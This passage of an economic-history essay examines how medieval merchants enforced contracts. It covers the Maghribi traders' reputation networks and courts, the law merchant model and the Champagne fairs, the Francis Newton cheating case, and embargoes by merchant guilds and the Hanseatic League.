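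Bernstein observes that in all five cases the person whose anger mattered was either a great merchant or exceptionally well connected, and none of the five accused traders was completely excluded. The letters show that news of misconduct travelled and that third parties sometimes acted on it, but they contain no example of a group expelling a member.

### How much the courts mattered

Scholars in this debate agree that Maghribi traders went to court but disagree about whether the prospect of a lawsuit kept overseas agents honest. Greif went through the 745 documents in Gil's main collection and found 29 court papers. Of these, 17 had nothing to do with trade, and 13 of the 17 concerned the estates of dead traders, which the law required a court to settle. Only three of the 29 recorded a dispute over agency, though another three, such as promissory notes, might have come out of one. By Greif's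 count, the references in Edwards and Ogilvie's article lead to at most four agency lawsuits between Maghribis, and the article cites one of them 13 times.

That much-cited case dates from 1085. Judah b. Moses b. Sughmar, a merchant in Alexandria, had formed a partnership about ten years earlier with Abraham b. Faraj. Abraham then avoided him and sent neither accounts nor money. Judah sued only when he heard that Abraham was in Fustat. The two had begun without a legal contract, which made the claim harder to prove. Judah evidently thought it was worth going to court, but Abraham had been able to avoid settling for a decade.

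In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie answer that such counts prove little. Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic script, while the geniza customarily preserved writing in Hebrew characters, so lawsuits before Muslim judges would have left little trace in the geniza. Greif complains that in 2008 they used the same documents to show that the traders relied widely on the law. His complaint about consistency is fair, but the geniza may still underrepresent these lawsuits.

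Greif's other replies answer the objection better. Arabic papers did get into the storeroom, because people often cleared out their documents without sorting them, and one modern edition contains 159 Arabic legal documents. Merchants also filled their letters with personal and business news and would probably have mentioned suing one another. The most useful comparison comes from 105 previously unpublished legal documents about partnerships, edited by the historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and among these Greif finds no clear agency dispute and at most three trade disputes of any kind. Of the other 70, which concern local commerce and industry, 22 record a dispute. All 105 passed through the same storeroom, so the custom about scripts cannot easily explain this difference, unless long-distance merchants were much more willing than local ones to use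 Muslim courts.

Lawsuits could be rare because the courts deterred cheating well, so Greif also examines what the courts could do and finds their powers limited. The Jewish court did not award damages or charge interest on late payments, and it had trouble finding people who had moved away. Goldberg found no mention of excommunication in the eleventh-century material. Jewish leaders discouraged their communities from using Muslim courts.

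Involvement with the Muslim authorities could also be dangerous. Abraham b. Saadya, a Maghribi trader, sent his brother and his son to Fustat with goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who fled and left a large debt. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him escape, confiscated the goods and arrested Abraham's son and another relative, both of whom died after being tortured. The brother eventually recovered the goods with a bribe, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court to help him get them back from his brother.

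Other evidence suggests that legal enforcement mattered to the traders. Bernstein reports the historians' argument that merchants who used standard legal forms so carefully must have wanted to keep the option of suing. She also notes that in about two-thirds of *suhba* relationships, the same two people also had one or more partnerships, which a court might enforce. A trader could not sue a friend for neglecting his flax, for example, but the two might also be partners in a cargo of silk. The finding that three-quarters of agency relations had no legal contract therefore overstates how far the traders did business without law.

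Traders often served as lay judges in the Jewish court, and Goitein wrote that in business matters it had largely the character of a merchants' court. Greif accepts that the court helped reputation to work by publicizing misconduct, defining what counted as misconduct and recording that people had kept their agreements. Because the court could shame a trader but seldom compel him, it falls somewhere between private order and public law, and the two sides disagree partly over how to classify it.

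### Goldberg's view

Both sides quote Goldberg and find some support in her writings. Greif cites her 2005 thesis for the view that the merchant community, not the legal system, provided much of the redress, particularly in agency. He also quotes her statement in *Making Reputation Work* (2011) that the evidence for reputation "cannot be so easily dismissed" as Edwards and Ogilvie suggest. But in a 2012 article that Bernstein quotes, Goldberg described merchants' occasional threats to one another's reputations, made to prevent cheating, as "a very minor plank" on top of an important framework of market and legal institutions.

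In her book on the Geniza merchants, she added that nothing suggests their community ever excluded a full-fledged merchant or had the power to. This is hard to reconcile with the coalition. The usual defence is that an effective threat need never be carried out, but it is weaker here because the letters contain serious accusations. If everyone was supposed to shun a cheat, the other merchants should have had reason to do so in the cases of Abun and Yahya.

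Greif told Bernstein that a complete boycott was not necessary. His model supports this to some extent, since even partial shunning can lower the wage enough to make trade worthwhile. But partial shunning is much harder to distinguish from the ordinary caution any merchant would show towards a man with a bad reputation.

Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to keep one another honest, but they deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. Greif says that he never claimed it was exclusive and that they have accepted his real position while rejecting a caricature. Yet his 1989 article, as Bernstein quotes it, described an implicit contract under which each coalition merchant would "employ only member agents". By 2012 he treated the preference for members as a prediction of the model, not a rule that anyone had to follow. The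 two sides still disagree about how much membership mattered, which was the most important question for outsiders.

### A network without a membership

Bernstein thinks reputation could have supported the trade without any coalition. She describes the Maghribis as a small-world network, in which relatively few long-distance links join tight local clusters, so a message can get between almost any two people in a few steps. A merchant in Tunisia who wanted to know about a trader in Fustat could ask one of the Tahertis, who could ask Nahray.

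Traders could learn news within their own town with almost no effort. They met at the synagogue and at auctions, married into one another's families and liked to do business in front of witnesses. A few great merchants linked the towns. Ibn Awkal did a great deal of business with the Tahertis and had trained Musa al-Majjani, who became his long-term overseas agent in Tunisia. In the next generation Nahray, whose mother was a Taherti, was a partner of both that family and Hayyim b. Ammar. The merchants' representatives also linked the towns, because they received and passed on the mail. They could see who had stopped writing to whom, and traders took silence as a sign of displeasure.

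The traders used the word *jah* for the standing and connections that made a person useful to know. A merchant with a great deal of *jah* could create or block opportunities for his associates. In Bernstein's view, this is why men who worked for Ibn Awkal or Nahray sometimes covered losses they did not owe. Ibn Awkal's nephew in Palermo, for example, lost money on some of his uncle's flax and made it up from profits on pepper and silk that he could have kept.

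In this account, merchants had reason not to cheat even if nobody promised to shun anyone, because lost associates would have been very hard to replace. A *suhba* had to begin face to face, new partners wanted references, and a typical trader dealt with about fifty people at a time. He had built up his first connections as a young man travelling for his master. Building a second set in middle age would have taken years, and sudden travel by a man who used to stay at home might have looked suspicious. Three-person partnerships added to the pressure not to cheat, since cheating one partner could mean losing both.

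Bernstein's network explains severe but incomplete punishment, such as Abun's, better than the coalition does. It also accounts for the importance of a few great men, whereas Greif describes a fairly equal group of middling traders. But Bernstein acknowledges that the surviving letters are too patchy to map the network, so she infers its shape from the connections of its best-documented members. The network may have done little for a small merchant in Palermo who dealt with a small merchant in Tunisia, but the letters of such merchants are missing.

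### Dealings with people outside the group

The Maghribis did a good deal of business with outsiders but seldom entrusted goods to them overseas. In Greif's sample, two per cent of the overseas agents were Muslims. Edwards and Ogilvie cite 25 references as evidence that such relations were more common. Greif traces these references to six Muslim agents and partners, or ten at most. The same letters contain at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners, so he puts the Muslim share at between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent.

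Religious hostility does not seem to be why traders rarely sent cargoes to people of other faiths. Goitein was struck by the "astonishing degree" of cooperation between the faiths, and at least 16 of the 159 Arabic legal documents record economic ties across religious lines. Only one of these concerns long-distance trade, a Jewish trader's complaint that a Muslim judge had confiscated his goods. People of different faiths would share a workshop in Fustat, where, unlike in long-distance trade, each could keep an eye on the other.

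Jewish traders in Italy are a better test, because they shared the Maghribis' religion. The Maghribis kept up communal ties with them and considered trade with the Christian world highly profitable, but Greif finds no agency relations between the two groups. Agency relations with Jews from Muslim Spain were also rare. His model predicts this pattern, since outsiders cost more to keep honest.

Bernstein's evidence allows another explanation. The most important postal routes joined Egypt, Tunisia and Sicily, and merchants had far more trouble with overseas agents beyond the reach of the post. A merchant might have avoided using any agent in Italy because he could not check the prices there. The letters make it hard to choose between these explanations, because people outside the group were often also beyond the reach of the post.

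The boundary between Maghribi traders and outsiders could shift. In Egypt, Maghribis married into the families of local Jewish traders and then moved more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families already traded. A Maghribi's recommendation could evidently also earn an outsider some of the trust given to insiders. In two letters, Maghribi traders asked associates to look after Muslim friends, and they vouched for two of these friends as men who could be trusted with goods.

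It is harder to establish whether the group protected the outsiders who did deal with its members. The merchants' representative may have protected them. Goitein described his main task as looking after the interests of people who were absent or foreign, and he needed to attract overseas business. He would collect a stranger's debts under a power of attorney and sometimes arbitrate. But many of the "foreigners" he served were Maghribis from other ports, so his work is not good evidence of how a Muslim or a Latin Christian would have fared. In some towns strangers did have protection, but from the government, whose Muslim officials made local merchants cover a bankrupt colleague's debts to foreigners.

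Bernstein's network could discipline outsiders more easily than it could protect them. It had no membership list, so a Muslim trader who cheated Nahray might lose the business of everyone who listened to Nahray, just as a Maghribi would. But a Muslim cheated by a Maghribi could use the network only if he knew somebody whose word counted in it. A man with *jah* of his own might know such a person, but a stranger on his first voyage would not, and in that respect he would be little better off than he was with Greif's coalition.

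The few recorded disputes with outsiders suggest that outsiders turned to the authorities instead. Five of the 83 documents in Greif's random sample mention a legal dispute over trade between particular people. Two of these are between Maghribis, two are debt disputes with Muslim traders, and one is with a Jew from outside the group. Three of the five therefore involve outsiders, who were a tiny share of the overseas agents. The comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers are very small and Maghribis owed money to many people whom they would never have employed as agents. But other cases are consistent with this. One Maghribi trader fell behind in paying the crew of a Muslim ship, whom he blamed for a costly delay to his flax, and they sent soldiers after him. Another had a dispute with a Christian partner, apparently over money, and fled before the case was heard. He said that the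 partner had produced a false witness against him.

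## Court and fair records: the law merchant

An outsider cheated by a Maghribi needed a friend inside the network to take up his complaint. A judge open to everyone could hear the complaint instead, provided that people had a reason to obey him. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) set out to show that merchants could have such a reason even if the judge could not arrest anyone or seize goods. They had in mind the law merchant, the customs and courts that in the traditional account governed medieval trade across borders, and the great fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Historians have since shown that many judges at the fairs could arrest people, but the model still helps to show when such a court would protect a stranger.

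### A judge with no power to compel

In the model, two traders never meet twice, and nobody can see what happened in other people's deals. Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a trader does better by cheating whatever his partner does, although both gain if both are honest. A trader's payoffs are:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −β |
| Trader cheats | α (more than 1) | 0 |

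Because traders don't learn who has cheated, nobody loses future business by cheating, so everyone cheats. Multilateral reputation could keep them honest, but in a large community, spreading the news it depends on would cost too much. The judge instead tells traders only whether a partner has failed to pay a judgment. Under this system, a deal goes through six stages.

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether his partner has an unpaid judgment. Both partners know who has asked.
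2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the query in stage 1.
4. The judge establishes the facts without error. If an honest trader's partner cheated, the judge awards the honest trader J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J, because he may have to sell assets at a loss to raise the money.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid judgment.

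Two traders deal honestly if each has asked about the other's record and neither has a judgment against him. Otherwise they cheat, which in practice means refusing to deal, so a man with an unpaid judgment never earns anything again.

For this to be self-enforcing, the cheat must prefer paying to losing all his future trade, so f(J) can be at most (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next. The victim must find it worthwhile to appeal, so J must be at least C. And the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, α − 1. Together, the conditions are

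(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The article's most demanding example is easier to follow with its figures multiplied by three. An honest deal then earns 3 livres (French pounds) and the query costs 1, leaving 2. Cheating an honest partner earns 21, 18 more than dealing honestly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trader's future deals are worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. The judge orders a payment that costs the cheat 18. Half of it is lost in the transfer, and the 9 that reach the victim just cover the 9 he spent on his complaint. Every condition is only just met. If people traded less often and the discount factor fell to 0.8, future deals would be worth only 8. The cheat would ignore the judgment, so the victim would not complain, and everyone would cheat.

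The victim in this example gets back only the cost of complaining. The amount he lost in the deal, β, does not appear in the conditions. The judge has to deter cheating, but he can do so without repaying the victim's loss.

A dishonest judge might also threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse if each expects one payment to lead to endless demands. But future trade must be worth more to sustain this refusal than to sustain honesty alone. In the example, a trader who pays a bribe of 1 and then cheats his partner clears 21 − 1 − 1 = 19 before he gives up trading. If he refuses, he loses today's deal and keeps future trade worth 18, so he pays. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that the hardest bribe to prevent would come from a cheat who wants the judge to hide his record. Strangers would probably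 suffer most from this, because a regular trader has more chances to come to an arrangement with the judge.

### Whom the judge protects

Traders don't have to belong to a group to use this judge. A newcomer with no judgment against him can pay the fee, trade and appeal on the same terms as a man who has come for twenty years. The reasons Greif gives for ignoring strangers' complaints are also much weaker here. The judge looks into the deal itself, so the plaintiff does not need a reputation, and a false complaint costs the accuser C and wins him nothing.

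The protection still has gaps. A newcomer who does not know that he must ask before dealing, or cannot afford to, has no right of appeal. His partner knows this and will cheat him. A trader who discovers bad cloth only when he unpacks it at home may have to travel back to complain, and the trip could cost more than the award. Only the two parties to a deal can appeal, so a third party harmed by the deal has no remedy.

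All traders in the model go on trading forever, so a newcomer is as trustworthy as anyone else. Suppose instead that everybody knows a stranger will never return. He has no future trade to lose, so a judge without police cannot make him pay, and nobody should give him goods on credit. He could still safely give credit to a regular trader, who would lose business with everyone else by defaulting.

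### Who enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs

Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns in Champagne. From about 1180 until the 1290s they were the centre of European trade, where Italians bought Flemish cloth and sold spices. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the evidence on how merchants there enforced contracts and found no private judges.

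The Champagne fairs had many public courts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and their bailiffs heard cases involving foreign merchants. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the same business. A 1252 charter for the town of Provins let foreign merchants take their cases to the mayor instead of the count's officials. The priory of St Ayoul had the right to judge cases in Provins for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and had so much work that it customarily sat until midnight on the seventh. Litigants could also appeal. In 1306, after the wardens dismissed a Genoese merchant's claim against another Italian, he took it to the Parlement de Paris, the French king's high court.

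The counts also protected people on the road. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France and complained that such injuries would ruin his fairs. The counts earned a large income from the fairs and offered their guarantees to everyone who came, not just to favoured guilds or towns.

Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that a local lord could appoint the judges and that the fairs imprisoned cheats. But they also describe merchants as developing their own law without state enforcement, a description that does not fit Champagne.

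Part of the model may still fit the Champagne fairs. The wardens could arrest a debtor in Troyes but not in Florence. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that before 1260 merchants usually paid because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and he would have lost too much trade by doing so. In the model, too, merchants pay judgments because they would lose too much trade by defaulting, but they would lose it because other merchants would refuse to deal with them. At Champagne a defaulter would have stayed away for fear of arrest, so a foreign creditor did not need the cooperation of merchants who had lost nothing. After 1260 the wardens could also threaten to ban a town's merchants from the fairs if its authorities would not make a debtor pay, but in one case London put them off for seven years.

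### The debate over a uniform merchant law

Milgrom and colleagues also accepted an older view that by the end of the eleventh century the law merchant gave much of Europe a uniform set of commercial rules. This would have greatly helped strangers, who would have known the rules wherever they went.

Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that no universal body of merchant law existed. The phrase "law merchant" first appears in the late thirteenth century, and only in England, where it referred mainly to special procedures in certain courts, open to local people as well as international merchants. In the Carta Mercatoria of 1303, a charter for foreign merchants, King Edward I ordered his officers to do speedy justice according to the law merchant, but also to investigate contract disputes by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made the contract. The idea of a universal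 merchant law caught on in the seventeenth century, when English lawyers were fighting over which courts should hear commercial cases.

Medieval merchants may not have needed uniform rules. Kadens (2012) argues in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* that customs usually changed when they moved from place to place, and that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Foreign merchants could trade under unfamiliar customs because brokers and other intermediaries helped them. A stranger who relied on a broker presumably also had to worry about the broker's honesty.

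*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble 2025) reports that archival research has produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. It also criticizes the milder claim that merchant law was largely customary and essentially the same everywhere. Merchants' practices did gradually supply new legal principles, but this does not show that a coherent body of merchant law existed at any particular date.

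The judge in the 1990 model does not need uniform rules, because he could identify cheats well enough using local ones. The model depends much more on victims noticing the cheating and complaining, and on other traders then refusing to deal with a cheat who will not pay.

### A cheat who stayed in business

This system failed in the case of Francis Newton, a London grocer whom *Cheating Pays* (Kadens 2019) follows through three lawsuits. In 1622 the Court of Star Chamber found Newton guilty of cheating on weights for nearly a decade, fined him £1,000, and made him apologize in front of his guild, the Grocers' Company.

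Newton had good reason to fear for his reputation. He dealt repeatedly with dozens of merchants, manufacturers and provincial shopkeepers, who gossiped in inns and taverns and could easily have found another grocer. The guild could fine and imprison its members, and London had many courts. Yet none of the people he was accused of cheating sued him or complained to the guild. John Wall, a rival grocer, and former apprentices with grudges made the case against him.

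The gossip spread widely, but many people did not believe it. Wall and two of the apprentices summoned a starchmaker, Aaron Kettle, to a tavern and told him Newton had rigged the scales against him. Kettle asked Newton about it and accepted his denial. Other customers noticed that the accusers asked for their business right after denouncing Newton. Newton also seems to have dealt honestly with people he knew could check the weight, and some of them spoke up for him.

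After his conviction, Newton lost some trade but kept many of his customers. He took on three more apprentices and owned property when he died in 1630. Wall bankrupted himself fighting Newton, and accused him of never paying the fine. In the model, an unpaid judgment ends a trader's career, although Newton's penalty was a fine, not an award to a cheated partner.

Kadens concludes that reputation may deter big frauds but often fails against small ones. A buyer notices when goods never arrive, but he may not notice that a chest of sugar is a few pounds short, and if he does, the seller can call it a mistake. The model's condition that the award must exceed the cost of complaining supports this, since a few pounds of sugar are not worth a lawsuit. One grocer in the 1620s cannot show how common this was then, or in the Middle Ages. But the files contain the testimony of 116 people, so the case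 is unusually good evidence that a cheat can stay in business even when others know about his cheating. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019) describes research on other London merchants of the period, who evaded the threat to their reputations in another way, by faking the signals of a good name.

The testimony also shows something of how the grocers treated people outside their trade. A customer once saw Newton prop up the scale with his foot while weighing a merchant's currants, and told him off. Newton answered that it was no deceit to gain from merchants. The Grocers' Company itself controlled the royal scale on which sellers from outside London had to have their goods weighed when selling to London grocers. The weighers were grocers, and they shaded the weights in favour of their fellow members.

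### The defence of the model

Almendares (2025) defends the model in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* while acknowledging doubts about the history. Almendares writes that all such games are artificial, but that this one shows how little traders need to know about one another, and suggests that a similar system might help today where going to court costs too much. Milgrom and colleagues had themselves called the model stylized and not set in any particular place or time.

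This is a fair defence of the mechanism, since a mistake about Champagne does not make the equations wrong. But the article was influential partly because it seemed to describe something that had worked, and the fairs can no longer serve as evidence that private judges were enough. Dyble cites the legal scholar Ralf Michaels, who thinks believers in the law merchant use the Middle Ages as a kind of thought experiment about law without a state. A thought experiment can show that such a court is possible, but not that merchants would keep their judge honest or complain when someone cheated them.

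### What real courts offered strangers

A merchant who had to leave for the next fair needed a quick decision. A late thirteenth-century account of the customs of the Champagne fairs describes the wardens' court as sitting three times a day and allowing adjournments of only one day. The court may not always have been this quick. The first article of a plan to revive the fairs, drawn up between 1315 and 1322, was a request that cases against merchants be heard as early and briefly as possible.

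Foreigners also worried that local people would side with one another. The Carta Mercatoria therefore required half the jury in a foreign merchant's lawsuit to be foreign merchants, except in capital cases or when too few of them were in town. These jurors knew the merchant's trade and had no local loyalties.

English merchants and foreigners could get a hearing without a court of their own. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012) describes how merchants at the fair of St Ives often sued in a local court that heard all kinds of cases and kept its formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. According to *Market Courts and Lex Mercatoria in Late Medieval England*, Ipswich and Bristol held special sessions during their fairs but dealt with merchant law in the ordinary town court at other times.

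Foreigners at Champagne could also choose among courts, which earned fees from their cases and so had reason to treat them well. The fair towns had no powerful body of local merchants to demand privileges at the foreigners' expense. But this protection lasted only as long as it suited the ruler. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. In 1291 the king had Italian merchants in France arrested and released them for large payments. In January 1297, with France and Flanders in conflict, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The yearly tax revenue of the other five fairs, which had been about 5,800 livres in 1275 and 8,400 in 1296, fell to about 3,300 by 1298–9. Some Flemish merchants could not pay what they owed at the fairs because the crown had taken their goods, and the authorities then banned them from the fairs for not paying.

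## Embargoes by merchant guilds and the Hanseatic League

In 1297 royal officials sold the goods of Flemish merchants at Lagny. The merchants could hardly expect the king's courts to help them, but they could threaten to stop coming. Merchants had long used that threat against rulers. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a 10 per cent tariff instead of the 5 per cent that Islamic law specified. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge. Rulers could also harm foreigners by failing to protect them. At Boston in England, in about 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and English merchants beat and robbed the Flemings.

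Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that boycotts of this kind became too weak to deter rulers as trade grew, and that guilds solved the problem. A merchant guild was an association of wholesale traders, usually from one town, with legal privileges there and sometimes a branch abroad. Greif (2006) sets out the model in full in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

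### Why one merchant's boycott does not deter a ruler

Suppose that merchants bring goods to a city each year, and each additional merchant adds less to its trade than the one before. With x merchants, the year's trade is worth 200x − x² pounds, which is highest when x is 100. The city takes 7 per cent of this in tax and spends 6 per cent on protecting the merchants, so it keeps 1 per cent.

| Merchants | Value of the year's trade | What the city keeps |
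|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99 | 9,999 | 99.99 |
| 95 | 9,975 | 99.75 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 75 |

With 100 merchants, the city spends 6 pounds protecting each one. If it leaves one unprotected, it saves 6 pounds, but he never comes back, which costs the city 0.01 pounds a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a yearly loss that starts next year is worth nine times as much today, so his boycott costs the city 0.09 pounds. If four friends hear what happened and stay away too, the five boycotts together cost the city 2.25 pounds, still less than the 6 pounds it saved.

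The boycott is weak because trade is most valuable when one more merchant would add nothing to it, so the city loses little if a few merchants stay away. In this small example, eight friends would be enough to deter the city. But Greif's proof assumes that each merchant accounts for a vanishingly small share of trade, and under that assumption no fixed number of friends per victim would be enough.

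A guild can call all 100 merchants away at once. The city would then lose 100 pounds a year, worth 900 today, and the most it could save by protecting nobody is 600. In general the threat works if

c ≤ (τ − c)δ/(1 − δ)

where τ is the tax and c the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade, and δ is the discount factor. In the example, 6 per cent is less than 9 per cent. The guild doesn't even have to notice every offence. If the neglect of one merchant leads to an embargo only one time in a hundred, the city expects to lose 9 pounds and saves only 6.

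### Why a guild must punish embargo-breakers

In the simplest version of the model, merchants obey the embargo because they expect the city to rob anyone who breaks it. The city would rob them because it expects no trade the next year whatever it does. Greif finds this implausible, since a city desperate for trade would welcome embargo-breakers.

The city would also have a reason to treat them well. When only 50 merchants come, losing one costs the city about 1 pound a year, which has a present value of 9 pounds, and protecting him also costs 9 pounds. Up to 50 merchants can therefore rely on bilateral reputation without the guild's help. They also have a strong motive to go, because the average merchant now trades goods worth 150 pounds instead of 100.

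If 50 merchants go back, the embargo costs the city only 25 pounds a year, which has a present value of 225 pounds. The city can save 600 pounds by protecting nobody, so the threat of an embargo no longer deters it. The guild therefore has to keep those 50 merchants away, although each of them would gain by going.

Greif thinks guilds could make their members obey embargoes because many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who lost those rights lost a steady income. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a man of Ypres or Douai who defied the guild's decisions could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, or load his cloth with theirs. Anyone who broke this ostracism was fined five shillings.

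Genoa's government, which acted as a guild for its merchants, also watched for embargo-breakers. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz in Persia confiscated the goods of many Genoese, and Genoa forbade trade with the city. Three years later Tommaso Gentile, a Genoese bound for China, fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because illness had forced him onto that road and he had carried no merchandise. The embargo led to a promise of compensation in 1344, but when the Genoese went back, robbers took their goods and killed many of them.

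### The German embargoes

The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, began as an association of German merchants trading abroad and became a loose federation of some 200 towns. Its merchants had a Kontor, or trading settlement, in Bruges, where they had held privileges since 1252. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment there, they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg along with most of the other foreign merchants. They returned two years later with their old privileges confirmed, new concessions on weights and measures, and the right to trade directly with other foreigners.

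According to Greif, Bruges then ignored its agreement with the Germans but respected the rights of the better-organized Italians and Spaniards. The Kontor could give orders only to Germans who were in Bruges, not to those who might come during an embargo. In 1307 the Germans left for Aardenburg again, this time alone, to make Bruges keep the agreement. They stayed away until 1309, when Bruges gave in, and trade in Flanders flourished for the next fifty years.

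Greif thinks the Germans succeeded in 1307 because they had learned to discipline one another in a dispute with Norway. In 1284 Norwegians attacked and pillaged a German ship. The German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. *Episode 5 Bergen Bruges*, from a history podcast on the Hanseatic League, explains that Norway was vulnerable because many Norwegians had given up farming to catch fish for export. The German chronicler Detmar wrote of a famine so great that the Norwegians had to make amends. Most of those who went hungry must have had no part in the attack. When Bremen refused to join the embargo, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor.

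The largest embargo, against Flanders, began in 1358. The Hansa wanted compensation for losses its merchants had suffered there during the war between England and France. Its first general assembly, the Diet, had taken control of the Bruges Kontor in 1356, and it now threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant who disobeyed. Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, which refused them, and to Kampen, a Dutch town outside the League, which accepted. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* describes how grain grew scarce in Bruges until the Flemings made peace in the summer of 1360 and accepted almost all the Hansa's demands.

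Later embargoes were less successful. In 1388 the Hansa left Flanders to get compensation for German merchants whom Bruges had arrested, and whose goods it had seized, ten years earlier. The Prussian towns had no direct stake in the dispute and went on trading. After four years the Hansa obtained 11,100 Flemish pounds but had abandoned many of its other demands.

An embargo on England in 1435 failed outright. The Hansa wanted to settle the terms of its charters in England without discussing the rights of English merchants in Prussia. It closed the Steelyard, its base in London, and moved the merchants to Bruges. Cologne and the towns around the Zuider Zee ignored the embargo, and Cologne considered a separate treaty with the English. In April 1436 even the grand master of the Teutonic Knights, who ruled Prussia, let in six large English ships. The mayor of Danzig, one of two negotiators for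 the Hansa, saw that the Hansa's unity would not last and offered to discuss English rights in Prussia, although he had no authority to do so.

### How the League disciplined its towns

The model works only if the guild can punish embargo-breakers. The Hansa did threaten severe punishments, such as death and the loss of the smuggled goods during an embargo on Novgorod in Russia. But von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, find that the Hansa hardly ever expelled anyone for breaking an embargo. Bremen is the only town they know of that was expelled for this, and it did well enough. Its merchants had their own connections and privileges in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and they traded outside the Hansa for 74 years.

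In 1388 the Hansa chose not to expel the Prussian towns. The historian Philippe Dollinger, on whom both sides rely, called exclusion a two-edged weapon, because an excluded merchant could go on trading at the members' expense. When the Hansa expelled Christian Kolmer for evading its rules on English excise duties, he became an Englishman and made trouble for his former colleagues whenever he could.

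Towns broke embargoes openly and kept their membership, so an effective threat of punishment cannot explain why the records show few punishments. Von der Fehr and Harbord conclude that towns joined embargoes when it suited them. Zoomer, in *To his utter undoing in this world*, likewise describes how members' diverging interests complicated the Hansa's efforts to maintain its privileges in London and Bruges. Still, Bremen asked to rejoin in 1358, the year of the Flemish embargo, so membership may have become more valuable by then.

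Von der Fehr and Harbord think merchants could have obeyed embargoes even if nobody punished those who broke them. Guilds usually demanded compensation for the victims and resumed trade once the city paid. A city under embargo could therefore bring all the merchants back by paying, and had no need to build up trust with the few who broke the embargo. It would do better to rob them while it could, and merchants who expected this would not want to break the embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord list ten compensation payments that Bruges made to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, including 8,000 Flemish pounds for the murder of Germans at Sluis in 1438.

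The treatment of embargo-breakers fits this theory poorly. Dessí and Ogilvie report in *Social Capital and Collusion* that merchants inside and outside the Hansa smuggled goods during the embargo of 1358, and that the Flemish rulers afterwards gave extensive privileges to the two chief offenders, Kampen and Nuremberg. A merchant who knew of these privileges would not have expected to be robbed if he broke an embargo.

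### The case that guilds were monopolies

Ogilvie, who with Edwards disputes Greif's account of the Maghribis, argues in *Institutions and European Trade* that merchant guilds existed mainly to enrich their members and the rulers who licensed them. She writes that commercial monopolies "reduced the volume of exchange", in a passage quoted in *Merchant Guilds*, P2P Foundation's review of the book.

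Dessí and Ogilvie point out that most guilds were local. Their members sold goods in and around one town and had no foreign ruler to fear, yet they too obtained monopolies. In 1281 a court at Leicester banned a Flemish merchant from trading with the town's guild members because he had bought wool in the surrounding countryside, which the guild claimed for itself. At Goslar in Germany, the merchant guild charged newcomers 8 marks in 1290, while the richer craft guilds charged 3.

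Guild branches abroad did much the same. Every German who wanted to trade in Venice had to register with the German guild there. The German guild at Novgorod forbade its members to partner with Flemish, Walloon or English merchants, and the Genoese and Venetian guilds in the eastern Mediterranean forbade partnerships with members of other foreign guilds. In 1368 the Hansa gained privileges over the Skåne fair, the main international market of the Baltic. It then shut out English and Scottish merchants, and later Flemish and French ones.

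Guilds could also make trade more dangerous. In 1327 an association of Egyptian merchants in Alexandria, angry at the privileges the sultan had given Europeans, stirred up a riot against the Venetians in which several people died. Rivalry between trading cities also weakened embargoes. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 over confiscations by its ruler, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there.

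Greif replies mainly by asking why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to form guilds if guilds existed to exploit rulers. His answer is that a guild made the ruler's promise of safety believable, which brought him more trade to tax. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that rulers helped because they wanted money and had trouble collecting it. Suppose a town's trade can yield 100 pounds of tax in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and each is equally likely. The ruler cannot tell which kind of year it is, so a tax collector can always claim it was bad, hand over 40 and keep the rest. A collector is usually too poor to buy the right to the extra revenue in advance, but merchants can pool their capital. They can pay 30 pounds at the start of each year and 40 at the end, which gives the ruler 70, the full average yield, but they need a monopoly to recover this money.

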